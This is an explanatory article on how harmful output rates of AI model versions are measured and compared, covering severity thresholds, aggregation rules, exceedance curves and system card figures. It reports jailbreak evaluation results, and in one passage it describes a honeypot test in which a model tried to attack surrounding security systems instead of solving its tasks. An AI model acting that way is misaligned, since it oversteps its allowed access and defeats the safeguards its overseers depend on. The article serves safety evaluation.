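# Comparing harmful output rates across AI model versions: thresholds, quantiles and reference points

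## How a harmful output rate is measured

A harmful output rate is the share of an AI model's outputs that count as harmful. The outputs are mostly written answers from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The harm can range from abusive language to medical advice that injures the person who follows it. When developers release a new version of a model, they or outside testers often report whether its rate is higher or lower than the previous version's.

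Testers measure a harmful output rate by choosing requests, letting the model answer, and having a judge score each answer for harm. They set the score at which an answer counts as harmful, combine the verdicts by some rule and report the result as a share. Changing any of these steps can change the rate for the same model. Microsoft calls the rate a "defect rate" in its testing tools, and people who deliberately attack a model to make it misbehave call it an "attack success rate".

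An invented question from a user can illustrate each step of the measurement: "I'm on warfarin and I've had a headache since this morning. What can I buy for it?" Warfarin slows blood clotting.

### Requests and answers

Measuring a harmful output rate starts with choosing the requests to test. Some testers use fixed lists. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses five, ranging from 100 to 58,492 requests. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 real cases that physicians had sent to specialists for advice, plus 1,000 variants. Other testers sample what people actually type. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on the full chat histories of 1,252 paid participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which contained 202,590 conversations, 15,555 of them about health.

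The request mix is the kinds of requests in a test, the users they come from and the length of the conversations. A model's harmful output rate depends on this mix. Questions like the warfarin one would be common in a list about drug interactions but rare in a sample of everyday chatbot use, where most answers could hardly hurt anyone, so the same model would probably show a higher rate on the list. Long conversations also leave more room for a harmful answer than short ones.

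A list of test requests can also fail to match the policy it is meant to test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reread ten requests that an earlier test had filed under forbidden political activities. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly not break it.

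The model then answers, choosing its words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer on one try and a bad one on the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small models 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, while varying the random seed and the temperature (which sets how random the word choice is). For 18 to 28 percent of the requests, depending on the model, the model refused on some runs and complied on others. Suppose that on this try the model tells the warfarin user that ibuprofen or paracetamol from any pharmacy will do.

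### The judge and the severity score

The judge that assesses the answer can be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or another language model. Some judges give only a verdict, while others give a severity score, a number or grade for how harmful one output is. For example, a judge could score the warfarin answer as 0 (no harm), 1 (mild), 2 (moderate), 3 (severe) or 4 (death). The four harmful levels are World Health Organization classes, which clinicians applied to bad medical suggestions in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026). Taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding, so the judge gives the answer a 3.

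Physicians are the obvious judges of medical advice, but their time is scarce. Wu and colleagues had a panel of 29 physicians give 12,747 ratings of 4,249 possible actions, and then checked which of these actions each system recommended or omitted. Omissions accounted for more than 80 percent of the severe errors, so a judge who looks only for bad advice would miss most of them. By the same measure, a reply that recommended nothing would have carried the potential for severe harm in 37 percent of cases. The warfarin answer also omits a question about whether the user has hit their head.

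Testers use software to grade larger volumes of text. Microsoft's content filter uses classifiers to grade text as safe, low, medium or high. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had their health conversations graded by a language model from a different company than the model they were testing. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes a jury of language models, whereas Wu and colleagues used physicians. Software judges make mistakes, and these may differ between versions of the model being tested. Kaiyom and colleagues also found that several candidate judges refused to grade some answers, mostly the more harmful ones. Ungraded answers are left out of the count unless the tester decides otherwise, and leaving out the worst answers makes the measured rate too low.

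The measured rate also depends on what the judge sees. If the user had mentioned the warfarin last month and asked only about a headache today, a judge that saw only today's exchange might find nothing wrong with ibuprofen. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella scored the same answers twice, the second time with a profile drawn from the user's earlier conversations, and the share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. A software update can make a smaller change to what the judge sees without the tester noticing. In July 2025, Microsoft changed the default in its Python evaluation package so that the judge scores only the answer, whereas earlier releases had always included the question.

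A high score means greater harm on some scales and greater safety on others. In the rubric that Kempermann and colleagues set out in *Safe for Whom?* (2025), a 7 for severity means catastrophe, while a 7 for safeguards means exceptional protection. The overall safety score that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella took from the same rubric runs from 1 (most dangerous) to 7 (safest). Kaiyom and colleagues reported average scores between 0 and 1, where higher is also safer. An average score is not a harmful output rate, because a rate requires deciding which answers count as harmful.

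### The threshold

That is the job of the threshold, the severity score at which an output starts to count as harmful. On a scale where high means worse, the harmful output rate at a threshold *t* is

(number of scored outputs with severity *t* or higher) ÷ (number of scored outputs).

The same warfarin answer counts as harmful if the threshold is 2 (moderate harm) but not if it is 4.

Testers choose the score at which an answer counts as harmful, sometimes by accepting a default. Microsoft scores violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content from 0 to 7, where higher is worse, and its default threshold is 3. A 3 still passes, so answers count as harmful from 4 up, which is also where the label changes from "low" to "medium". Microsoft advises customers in fields that treat some content more sensitively to consider changing the threshold. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a scale where lower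 is worse and counted scores of 3 or below as high-risk. They called this threshold "our convention", and the rubric describes a 3 as somewhat unsafe.

When the judge assigns categories instead of numerical scores, researchers still have to choose which categories count as harmful. Larsen's judge sorted answers into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. For one model, 5.9 percent of answers were full compliance and 10.9 percent were partial compliance. Its harmful output rate is therefore 5.9 percent if only full compliance counts as harmful, and 16.8 percent if partial compliance counts too.

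### From verdicts to one rate

After scoring the answers, the tester needs an aggregation rule to combine the scores of single responses into one verdict. Three rules are common. The simplest is to count each response separately. Another, used by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, is to score a whole conversation by its worst response. The last is to send the same request several times and count the request as a failure if any answer is harmful.

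Suppose a conversation has three responses, the second of them to the warfarin question, and the judge scores them 0, 3 and 1. With a threshold of 2, one of the three responses is harmful. The conversation as a whole is harmful under the worst-response rule, but harmless if it is judged by its mean score, 1.3, or by its last response alone. Microsoft's software uses all three methods. Since January 2025 its Python package has taken the maximum score over a conversation for content safety, while the package's other evaluators that handle conversations take the mean by default. In Microsoft's .NET library, the code in *ContentSafetyService.cs* keeps only the score of the final turn.

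A larger version of the invented test has 200 conversations with three answers each. Twelve of the 600 answers score 2 or higher, and they fall in ten different conversations. The last row of the table covers a hypothetical case in which the tester sends every request ten times and each try has the same 2 percent chance of a harmful answer.

| Aggregation rule | What the tester counts | Harmful output rate |
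|---|---|---|
| Each response | 12 of 600 answers | 2% |
| Worst response in a conversation | 10 of 200 conversations | 5% |
| At least one harmful answer in ten tries | requests with one or more harmful answers | about 18% |

If each try has a probability *p* of producing a harmful answer, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one harmful answer in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. When *p* is 0.02 and *K* is 10, this is 0.18. Chouldechova and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a request with a 1 percent chance of producing a harmful answer per try has a 98 percent chance of producing at least one in 392 tries.

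A formula like this cannot turn any rate into any other, because the rates alone do not hold enough information. The twelve harmful answers could be in as few as four conversations or as many as twelve, so the conversation rate could be anywhere from 2 to 6 percent. The ten-try rate depends on how the risk is spread over the requests. If 2 percent of the requests always draw a harmful answer and the rest never do, the ten-try rate is 2 percent, the same as the one-try rate. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of this spread in an experiment with 100 requests. The one-try rate stayed near 20 percent under most settings, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as they increased the randomness. More requests had gone from practically no chance of success on each try to a small one, which makes at least one success likely over many tries.

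Two rates made by different rules estimate different things, and a larger sample does not make them comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing such rates is like comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. They found this mistake in published work, where one team reported 89 percent for its own method of attack and 31 percent for a rival. The first figure counted any success among 392 answers, while the second rested on a single answer. A tester can repair such a comparison afterwards only with detailed records of the individual answers. A rate's label may not show which rule was used, since different authors use "Top-1" for different rules.

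Results can also be combined in other ways. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) uses ten answers to each of 60 cases and reports the expected worst score among *k* of them, which preserves the scores and needs no threshold. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella grouped their conversations by user. About one in five health conversations was high-risk, but between 52 and 62 percent of users, depending on the country, had received at least one high-risk response. A stricter rule can lower the rate. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times to measure how often models repeated a clinician's harmful suggestions. For suggestions in the "death" class, the average was 32.1 percent, but it fell to 5.3 percent when they counted only suggestions that a model repeated in more than half of its runs.

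### Percentage points and percent

The difference between two versions' harmful output rates can be given as an absolute or a relative change. The absolute change is the new rate minus the old, and the relative change is the new rate divided by the old. If the rate drops from 2 percent to 1 percent, which is twelve harmful answers in 600 dropping to six, the absolute change is a fall of one percentage point and the relative change is one half, or a fall of 50 percent. The relative change sounds larger, but without the starting rate a reader cannot tell whether the halving removed ten harmful answers in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

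Absolute and relative measures can rank changes differently. In Lopez and colleagues' data, keeping only the frequently repeated suggestions cut the mild harm class by 36.6 percentage points, from 58.4 to 21.8 percent, and the "death" class by 26.8 points. The relative reduction was larger for "death", at 83.5 percent, than for mild harm, at 62.7 percent.

### Three views on comparing versions

People disagree about what to hold constant when comparing model versions. Some use the same severity score as the threshold for every version and compare the shares of outputs on the harmful side of it. Others measure how far the new version's rate is from that of a reference model, which can be the previous version, a frozen older one or a chosen outside system. A third group compares quantiles, the scores that cut off a given share of a model's outputs. They take a fixed slice, such as the worst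 5 percent, and look at how severe those outputs are.

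## How the same scores can show both a fall and a rise

People with different views on this can disagree about a new version even when they use the same severity scores. Suppose a tester sends the same 1,000 requests to an old and a new version of a model. One judge grades each response from 0 (no harm) to 4 (death), the scale used in the warfarin example. The tester counts every response separately, and the judge makes no mistakes.

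| Severity score | Old version, responses with this score | New version, responses with this score | Old version, share at or above it | New version, share at or above it | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 880 | 100% | 100% | none | none |
| 1 | 120 | 50 | 20% | 12% | −8 points | −40% |
| 2 | 60 | 35 | 8% | 7% | −1 point | −12.5% |
| 3 | 15 | 22 | 2% | 3.5% | +1.5 points | +75% |
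| 4 | 5 | 13 | 0.5% | 1.3% | +0.8 points | +160% |

A developer who sets the threshold at 1 can report that the harmful output rate fell from 20 percent to 12 percent, while an outside tester who sets it at 3 can report that the rate rose from 2 percent to 3.5 percent. Both are correct. Per 1,000 responses, the new version gives 95 fewer with mild or moderate harm and 15 more with severe harm or death. At a threshold of 1, all of these are counted together, so the drop outweighs the rise.

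A real model could change in this way if a new version recognised most questions about risky drug combinations and sent the user to a pharmacist, but gave longer and more specific instructions whenever it missed the risk. Its harmful responses would then be less frequent but more severe. In the table, 20 of the old version's 200 responses with any harm score 3 or 4 (10 percent), compared with 35 of the new version's 120 (29 percent).

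Whether mean severity rises or falls depends on the numbers assigned to the grades. With grades numbered 0 to 4, four mildly harmful answers count as much as one deadly answer, and the mean falls from 0.305 for the old version to 0.238 for the new one. If the grades were numbered 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 instead, the mean would rise from 0.575 to 0.596. The new version is also worse when only the ten worst responses from each version are compared, since all ten of its responses score 4, against five of the old version's.

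### Exceedance curves

The two "share at or above it" columns show which thresholds favour which version. A version's exceedance curve plots its harmful output rate at every possible threshold. The curve starts at 100 percent and falls or stays level as the threshold goes up.

On this scale, a version's mean severity is the sum of its shares at or above each threshold from 1 up, because a response with a score of 3 is counted three times, at thresholds 1, 2 and 3. For the old version, the sum is 0.20 + 0.08 + 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.305. A version can therefore have a lower mean and still have a higher curve at the severe end.

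If the new version's curve is never above the old version's, the new version's rate is no higher at any threshold. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance if the new curve is also strictly below the old one at some point. If the curves cross, as they do between 2 and 3 in the invented test, whether the rate rises or falls depends on the threshold.

Suppose the new version had instead produced 880, 60, 45, 12 and 3 responses at the five grades. Its rates at thresholds 1 to 4 would be 12, 6, 1.5 and 0.3 percent, each lower than the old version's rate at the same threshold. The size of the fall would still depend on the threshold, with a relative fall of 40 percent at thresholds 1 and 4 and 25 percent at thresholds 2 and 3.

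A crossing can also occur by chance, especially at the severe end, where there are few responses. If the two sets of 1,000 responses were independent samples, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rise at threshold 3 would run from about 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points. At threshold 4, where the count goes from 5 to 13, the interval just includes zero. The fall at threshold 1 is much more certain, with an interval of roughly 5 to 11 points. A tester with these data could therefore be confident that mild harm had become rarer, but only fairly confident that severe harm had become more common. A larger test might confirm the crossing or show that it was due to chance.

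### Agreeing on a range of thresholds

Economists met the same problem in measuring poverty. The usual poverty rate is the share of people with incomes below a poverty line, and people disagree about where the line should be. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* explains that this disagreement doesn't affect the comparison when one income distribution dominates the other, because the poverty rate then ranks the two the same way at every possible line. Several measures that account for how poor the poor are also give that ranking. When the cumulative distribution curves cross, the poverty rate's ranking depends on where the line is.

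Often a comparison only needs to give the same result across the range of lines that people seriously defend, rather than at every conceivable line. Atkinson (1987) proposed this test in *On the Measurement of Poverty*. He compared American incomes in 1974, 1979 and 1982, using lines from half of the official poverty line (three quarters for 1974) to one and a half times it. The share of people below the line was higher in 1982 than in 1979 for every line in this range. Observers could therefore agree that poverty had increased, but not by what percentage, because the size of the increase depended on the line.

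The curves for 1974 and 1979 crossed at the official poverty line, so the official rate was the same in both years. Poverty rose between 1974 and 1979 if measured with a lower line and fell if measured with a higher one. Atkinson concluded that nobody could rank the two years by this measure if the acceptable lines lay on both sides of the official one.

His restriction also applies to harmful outputs, with little change. In the invented test, people who all accept a threshold of either 1 or 2 can agree that the harmful output rate fell, and people who all accept 3 or 4 can agree that it rose. Only people whose acceptable thresholds include both 2 and 3 have to leave open whether it rose or fell. A dispute over a new version may therefore be narrower than it looks, and it can help to ask the parties which thresholds they would rule out before asking which one they prefer.

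Atkinson could say more about 1974 and 1979 by measuring both how many people were below the poverty line and how far below it they were. This combined measure, the poverty deficit, increased between the two years for a range of lines around the official one. The corresponding test for two curves, second-order stochastic dominance, compares the areas under them, accumulated from the worst end. It is a weaker condition than first-order dominance, so it can rank pairs that first-order dominance cannot.

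The same step works in the invented test. At threshold 2, a response that scores 2 counts as one unit of harm, a 3 as two units and a 4 as three. The old version has 60 + 30 + 15 = 105 units and the new one has 35 + 44 + 39 = 118, so the total harm at or above the threshold rose even though the share of responses there fell from 8 to 7 percent. By this measure, the new version is worse at thresholds 2, 3 and 4 and better only at threshold 1, where the count is again the ordinary sum of the scores.

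*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) recommends second-order comparisons for choosing between language models, particularly on toxicity and safety, where rare bad outputs matter most. It objects to an earlier proposal by Ulmer and colleagues to pick models by "almost" first-order dominance, a test that lets the curves cross by a limited amount. On its scales low scores are bad, and it argues that first-order comparison does not properly assess that end. The weakness comes from tolerating a crossing, since strict first-order dominance covers every threshold, including the most extreme. In the invented test, only about a fifth of the total gap between the two curves counts against the new version. A tester who tolerated a crossing of that size would declare the new version safer, even though that fifth consists entirely of severe and deadly answers.

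### Percentage points, percent and the side that is counted

Even when testers use a single threshold and agree on the direction of a change, its size depends on how they express it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports results from the company's own cyber jailbreak evaluations, which test whether a user can get a model to give forbidden help with cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

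| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 59% | 91.5% | +32.5 points | +55% |
| No refusal | 41% | 8.5% | −32.5 points | −79% |

All four changes describe the same improvement. The absolute change is the same size in both rows, because every request that moves into one row leaves the other. The relative changes differ because 32.5 points is a larger share of 41 than of 59. In general, if the harmful output rate starts at *h* and falls by *d*, its relative fall is *d*/*h* and the safe rate's relative rise is *d*/(1 − *h*). The two are equal only when *h* is 50 percent.

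The asymmetry grows as harm becomes rarer. At threshold 3 of the invented test, the harmful output rate rises by 75 percent, while the share of responses below the threshold falls from 98 to 96.5 percent, a relative change of about 1.5 percent. If a developer publishes only a safety score in the high nineties, a large relative rise in severe harm can look negligible.

One measure, the change in odds, is the same size whether we count refusals or non-refusals. The odds of a refusal are the number of refusals divided by the number of non-refusals, which is about 1.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 10.8 for Astra. The odds of a refusal rose by a factor of 7.5, and the odds of a non-refusal fell by the same factor. But few readers understand odds intuitively, and many would take "7.5 times the odds" to mean 7.5 times as many refusals, which is impossible when the starting rate is 59 percent.

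The 8.5 percent is also a rate of non-refusal, which differs slightly from a harmful output rate because a reply that does not refuse can still be too vague or wrong to help an attacker. Counting every non-refusal as harmful sets the lowest possible threshold, and the two versions could compare differently at a higher one. If Astra's non-refusals were more useful to attackers than GPT-5.6 Sol's, the reduction in seriously harmful help would be smaller than 79 percent.

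Relative change from a rate of zero is undefined, because calculating it requires dividing by zero. OpenAI also built a "honeypot" test, which gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. That is a fall of 56 points, or 100 percent. If Astra's successor then made the attempt in 1 percent of tests, the absolute rise would be one point, but the relative rise would be undefined. The true rate may also be above zero when the observed rate is zero. Zero attempts in 100 independent tests, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent.

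### When a gap shrinks and doubles

Many comparisons of model versions involve two rates for each version, because a developer wants to know whether an update helped one group of users as much as another. For example, a chatbot's harmful output rate might be 10 percent in Hausa and 5 percent in Spanish before an update, then 4 percent in Hausa and 1 percent in Spanish after it.

| | Hausa | Spanish | Gap in points | Ratio |
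|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10% | 5% | 5 | 2 |
| After the update | 4% | 1% | 3 | 4 |

The harmful output rate fell from 10% to 4% for Hausa speakers and from 5% to 1% for Spanish speakers. The gap between them shrank from five percentage points to three, but the ratio doubled from two to four. The gap narrows whenever the higher rate falls by more points (here, six against four), and the ratio grows whenever the lower rate falls by a larger percentage (here, 80% against 60%). Both can easily happen together when rates are falling towards zero.

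The difference matters for counting injuries. With 100,000 responses in each language, the update cuts the number of extra harmful responses in Hausa from 5,000 to 3,000. The ratio matters more to someone who suspects that the developer's safety work carries over poorly to Hausa, because it reflects that the update removed four fifths of the harmful responses in Spanish but only three fifths in Hausa. However, the ratio also depends on whether the tester counts harmful or safe responses. Spanish had 1.06 times as many safe responses as Hausa before the update and 1.03 times as many after it, so the relative gap in safe responses narrowed.

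A developer who says the update reduced the language gap and a critic who says it doubled the gap can therefore both be right. Giving all four rates takes little effort and lets readers work out either figure.

### Pass marks and school tests

The largest body of work on how thresholds affect trends comes from school testing in the United States. Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, states reported the share of students who reached a "proficient" score, and the public read changes in this share as signs that schools were improving or declining. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test, reports similar shares for three pass marks: basic, proficient and advanced. A pass mark is a threshold on a scale where higher is better, so the share of students who miss it corresponds to a harmful output rate.

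Holland (2002), in *Two Measures of Change in the Gaps Between the CDFs*, studied two ways of measuring the gap between groups of students. Both use the cumulative curve, which gives the share of students at or below each score and is an exceedance curve turned upside down. The vertical distance between two groups' curves is the difference in their pass rates at a given passing score. The horizontal distance is the difference between their scores at the same percentile. Holland showed that even when the curves only shift a little to the left or right, the two distances can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a gap has grown, and illustrated this with NAEP data.

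The effect is easy to see with larger shifts than Holland's. Suppose two groups have bell-shaped scores with means of 55 and 45 and a standard deviation of 10, and both groups gain ten points. The horizontal gap between them stays at ten points. With a pass mark of 50, the pass rates rise from 69 and 31 percent to 93 and 69 percent, so the gap in pass rates narrows from 38 percentage points to 24. With a pass mark of 70, they rise from 7 and 1 percent to 31 and 7 percent, so the gap widens from 6 percentage points to 24.

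This happens because scores cluster around a hump in the distribution. Ho (2007) explains in *Discrepancies Between Score Trends from NAEP and State Tests* that when scores rise steadily, students cross a pass mark fastest while the most crowded part of the distribution is passing it. The same improvement therefore changes the pass rate more at a mark near the hump than at one far from it. Harmful output rates should behave the same way. If a judge scores many answers just above the threshold, a slight improvement in those answers can cut the rate sharply, while the same improvement in much worse answers leaves the rate unchanged.

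Holland wrote about gaps, and Ho extended the argument to trends in a single group, the closer parallel to successive versions of a model. He compared changes in NAEP fourth-grade reading pass rates from 2003 to 2005 at each of the three marks, for the first fifteen states in alphabetical order. In Arizona the change ranged from a rise of one percentage point to a fall of two, depending on the mark. In Connecticut the pass rate fell at every mark, by one to five points. The Arizona changes are small and may be partly sampling error, but they show that a reversal can occur in real data.

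Ho also plotted two bell-shaped distributions with different means and different spreads. Curves of this kind always cross exactly once. If the old scores have mean *μ*₁ and standard deviation *σ*₁, and the new ones have *μ*₂ and *σ*₂, they cross at

*x* = (*μ*₁*σ*₂ − *μ*₂*σ*₁) ÷ (*σ*₂ − *σ*₁).

On a severity scale where higher is worse, suppose a model's mean severity falls from 2.0 to 1.8 while the standard deviation grows from 1.0 to 1.2. If the scores are normally distributed, the curves of harmful output rate against threshold cross at a severity of 3, and the new version has the higher rate at every threshold above that. Severity scores are seldom normally distributed, since most responses usually do no harm, so the formula is only a guide. Still, it suggests that testers should look for a crossing whenever a new version has a lower mean severity but more variable scores.

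*Testing Experts Develop New Method of Presenting Achievement-Gap Data* (Olson, 2002) reports that in one state in 1996, more than half of the fourth graders from low-income families scored below the basic mark in mathematics, compared with about 23 percent of other students. By 2000, the shares had fallen to about 40 and 15 percent. The curves clearly showed that both groups had improved across the whole range of scores and that the gap had narrowed at almost every point, for instance from 26 score points to 20 at the 30th percentile.

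The choice of relative measure matters even here. In 2000, low-income students were about 2.7 times as likely to fail as the others. Unless "more than half" meant more than about 61 percent, that ratio had risen since 1996. But the ratio of the two pass rates had moved closer to one. Someone who looked only at the ratio of failure rates could have called the gap wider, even though poorer students in the state had gained ground by almost every other measure.

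### Attempts to remove the dependence

Educational statisticians also looked for measures that do not change with the pass mark. *Estimating Achievement Gaps* credits Holland, and Ho in *The Problem with "Proficiency"* (2008), with discovering the problem. It also describes a measure that converts each pass rate into a distance on a standard bell curve. If both groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, the difference between the converted rates is the same at every mark. In the example with means of 55 and 45, the difference is one standard deviation at marks of both 50 and 70, before and after the gain.

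In the 1,000-response test, the conversion gives a fall of 0.33 standard deviations at threshold 1 and a rise of 0.24 at threshold 3. The two versions' score distributions have different shapes, and no such conversion can change which version has the higher rate at a given threshold. The conversion is most useful for checking whether a single figure can summarize the whole change. A single figure is enough if the converted differences are roughly equal at several thresholds, but not if they have opposite signs.

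In a 2007 article, Ho favours a different statistic, the probability that a randomly drawn score from the later year is higher than one from the earlier year. It needs no pass mark, and renumbering the scale doesn't change it as long as the scores stay in the same order. Renumbering can change how means compare, as the severity grades showed. On the invented test, the new version does better by Ho's measure, because a randomly drawn new response is less severe than a randomly drawn old one 18.1 percent of the time and more severe 10.7 percent of the time, and the rest are ties.

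This stability has a drawback for safety purposes. The statistic uses only the order of each pair, so a pair with a mildly harmful old response and a harmless new one counts as much as a pair with a harmless old response and a deadly new one. The statistic suits Ho's purpose, which was to compare general progress on tests with different scales. A hospital worried about deadly advice would learn little from the 10.7 and 18.1 percent figures. Holland more modestly recommended accompanying any measure of a changing gap with a fuller display of the data.

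Such a display depends on what the tester publishes. Each threshold with a published rate for both versions gives one point on each version's exceedance curve. Ho needed at least three pass marks per state to estimate his statistic and left out states that reported only one or two, because the shapes of score distributions change unpredictably over time. By that standard, one harmful output rate per version is too little to reconstruct the curves. The counts at each severity grade would be enough, which for the invented test means five numbers per version.

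## The case for one fixed severity threshold

Supporters of a fixed threshold choose one severity level and apply it to every model version. They argue that a response that could injure someone should count the same whatever other models do, because the possible injury is the same. For example, if a chatbot advises someone on warfarin to take ibuprofen, that person's risk of bleeding doesn't depend on how often the previous version gave the same advice.

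A fixed threshold also lets people follow the level of harm over many releases, which matters when a rate drifts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports results for four successive models on the same set of deliberately difficult conversations. The share of responses that broke OpenAI's policy on sexual content involving minors rose from 7.6 percent to 9.2, 15.5 and then 19.0 percent. OpenAI tested only the last increase for statistical significance, found that it could be due to chance, and called the newest model comparable to the one before it. That is a fair description of the last increase, but over all three the rate rose to 2.5 times its starting level.

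### Where thresholds come from

Some scales describe each range of scores in words. *MME-Safety* (2026), a test for models that read both images and text, uses 0 for benign requests, 1 to 3 for minor and reversible harm, 4 to 6 for irreversible harm that doesn't kill, and 7 to 10 for lethal or catastrophic harm. A tester who sets the threshold at 4 counts only irreversible harm and can justify that choice without referring to any particular model.

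The same severity words mean different things on different scales, though. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) grades harm partly by who has to deal with it. Minor harm needs only simple personal measures, moderate harm needs a government or professional agency, and severe harm affects groups and needs national or international resources. The death of one person can therefore be moderate on this scale, below a "severe" threshold, while on the *MME-Safety* scale it scores at least 7 out of 10, which is in the top band.

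Other scales include the likelihood of harm. *Safe for Whom?* has a separate scale for how likely a particular user is to come to harm. Advising someone with no income to take on major debt gets a 7, the highest score. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper on how OpenAI trains models to give safe partial answers instead of flat refusals, combines likelihood and severity in four grades. If the worst plausible outcome is moderate harm, the response is graded "low" when that outcome is unlikely and "moderate" when its likelihood is more than trivial.

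A developer can also use its own content policy as the threshold, counting a response as harmful if the policy forbids it. Outsiders can hold the developer to a written policy, but violations vary in severity. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-main, the fast model in the GPT-5 system, did significantly worse than GPT-4o on sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers read the outputs and judged that they violated the policy but were low in severity. A tester with a higher threshold might have found no increase in harmful outputs.

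Thresholds on classifier scores are harder to defend, because a score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't correspond to a fixed level of injury. One remedy is to vary the threshold. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) compares responses to harmful requests in complete and incomplete form, using a language model as judge. As the threshold rose, fewer responses counted as harmful, but the gap between the two forms stayed at around 10 percent.

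### Deriving a threshold from expected harm

A more ambitious method is to estimate how much harm a threshold would let through. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try this in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* for capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. Unlike severity thresholds, which apply to single responses, capability thresholds apply to a whole model. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI word theirs differently, and the paper proposes a common minimum.

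For misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm, the paper calculates the expected harm of each type of attack:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success.

Suppose criminals attempt some kind of fraud 1,000 times a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raises the success rate to 8 percent, the expected harm rises to $16 million, of which AI accounts for $6 million. Anterola and colleagues add up these differences over all types of attack and multiply the total by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model.

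For cyberattacks, the authors estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. Their reference point is $1 billion, the amount of property damage that makes a single incident catastrophic under a California law. To stay below it, a developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5 percent of the public level. The authors acknowledge that this precision is illusory. The inputs are their own estimates, nearly three quarters of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing, and they assume that AI gives defenders no help. They make a strong claim only about public access, for which the estimated harm exceeds $1 billion across their whole range for baseline harm.

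A model reaches their proposed minimum for cyber risk by completing a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. Mythos Preview did so in six of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten, while earlier models never did. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the type of interval they use, a single success meets that requirement. They use expected harm to explain why this ability matters, but they base the threshold on the change from no completions to some, not on the dollar figures.

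The authors conclude that nobody can yet set a defensible minimum for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that none of the three terms in the formula has been observed.

Automated AI research, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, needs another approach. It has no precedent and could worsen many risks, so the authors see no workable way to model how it would lead to harm. They instead use the observed rate of AI progress, measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. A model crosses their threshold if it raises the rate of progress to at least five times the past trend for at least three months.

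This figure is consistent with both companies' thresholds. OpenAI's is a fivefold acceleration for several months, and Anthropic's is a doubling, assumed to last a year. Three months at five times the normal speed gives (5 − 1) × ¼ = 1 extra year of progress, the same as a year at double speed. By this test, Anthropic's models gained 16 points in the 134 days up to the release of Mythos Preview, or about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast, well short of five.

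Anterola and colleagues insist on measuring the past trend over a fixed period. If progress sped up by half every year and they always compared it with the year before, the ratio would stay at 1.5 and never reach five. If they compared it with the original trend instead, the ratio would pass five after four years. Harmful output rates can rise gradually in the same way. If each version's rate is 10 percent higher than the last, each rise looks small, but the rate more than doubles after eight releases.

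### OpenAI's scores for disallowed content

The longest public series of this kind comes from OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. A language model checks whether each response breaks OpenAI's policy, and OpenAI reports the share that doesn't. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers five successive flagship reasoning models. Subtracting its scores from 100 percent gives these harmful output rates:

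| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 20.0% | 12.3% | 16.9% | 20.0% | 29.2% |
| Hate | 19.2% | 7.3% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Self-harm | 7.4% | 3.9% | 1.3% | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 5.2% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% |

On self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol improved on its predecessor, but its rate was still about four times that of GPT-5.4. A reader who saw only the last two columns would miss the comparison with GPT-5.4. Some categories may be too small to support much interpretation. All the extremism scores in the card are consistent with a set of 53 conversations, and if that was the size, the rate of 7.5 percent, up from earlier, represents four bad responses. OpenAI concluded that the GPT-5.6 models performed similarly to earlier ones except on gore.

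OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and says in the card that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It repeats the warning in *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and gave it earlier for the mental health tests in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. OpenAI also tests the models without ChatGPT's filters and other safeguards.

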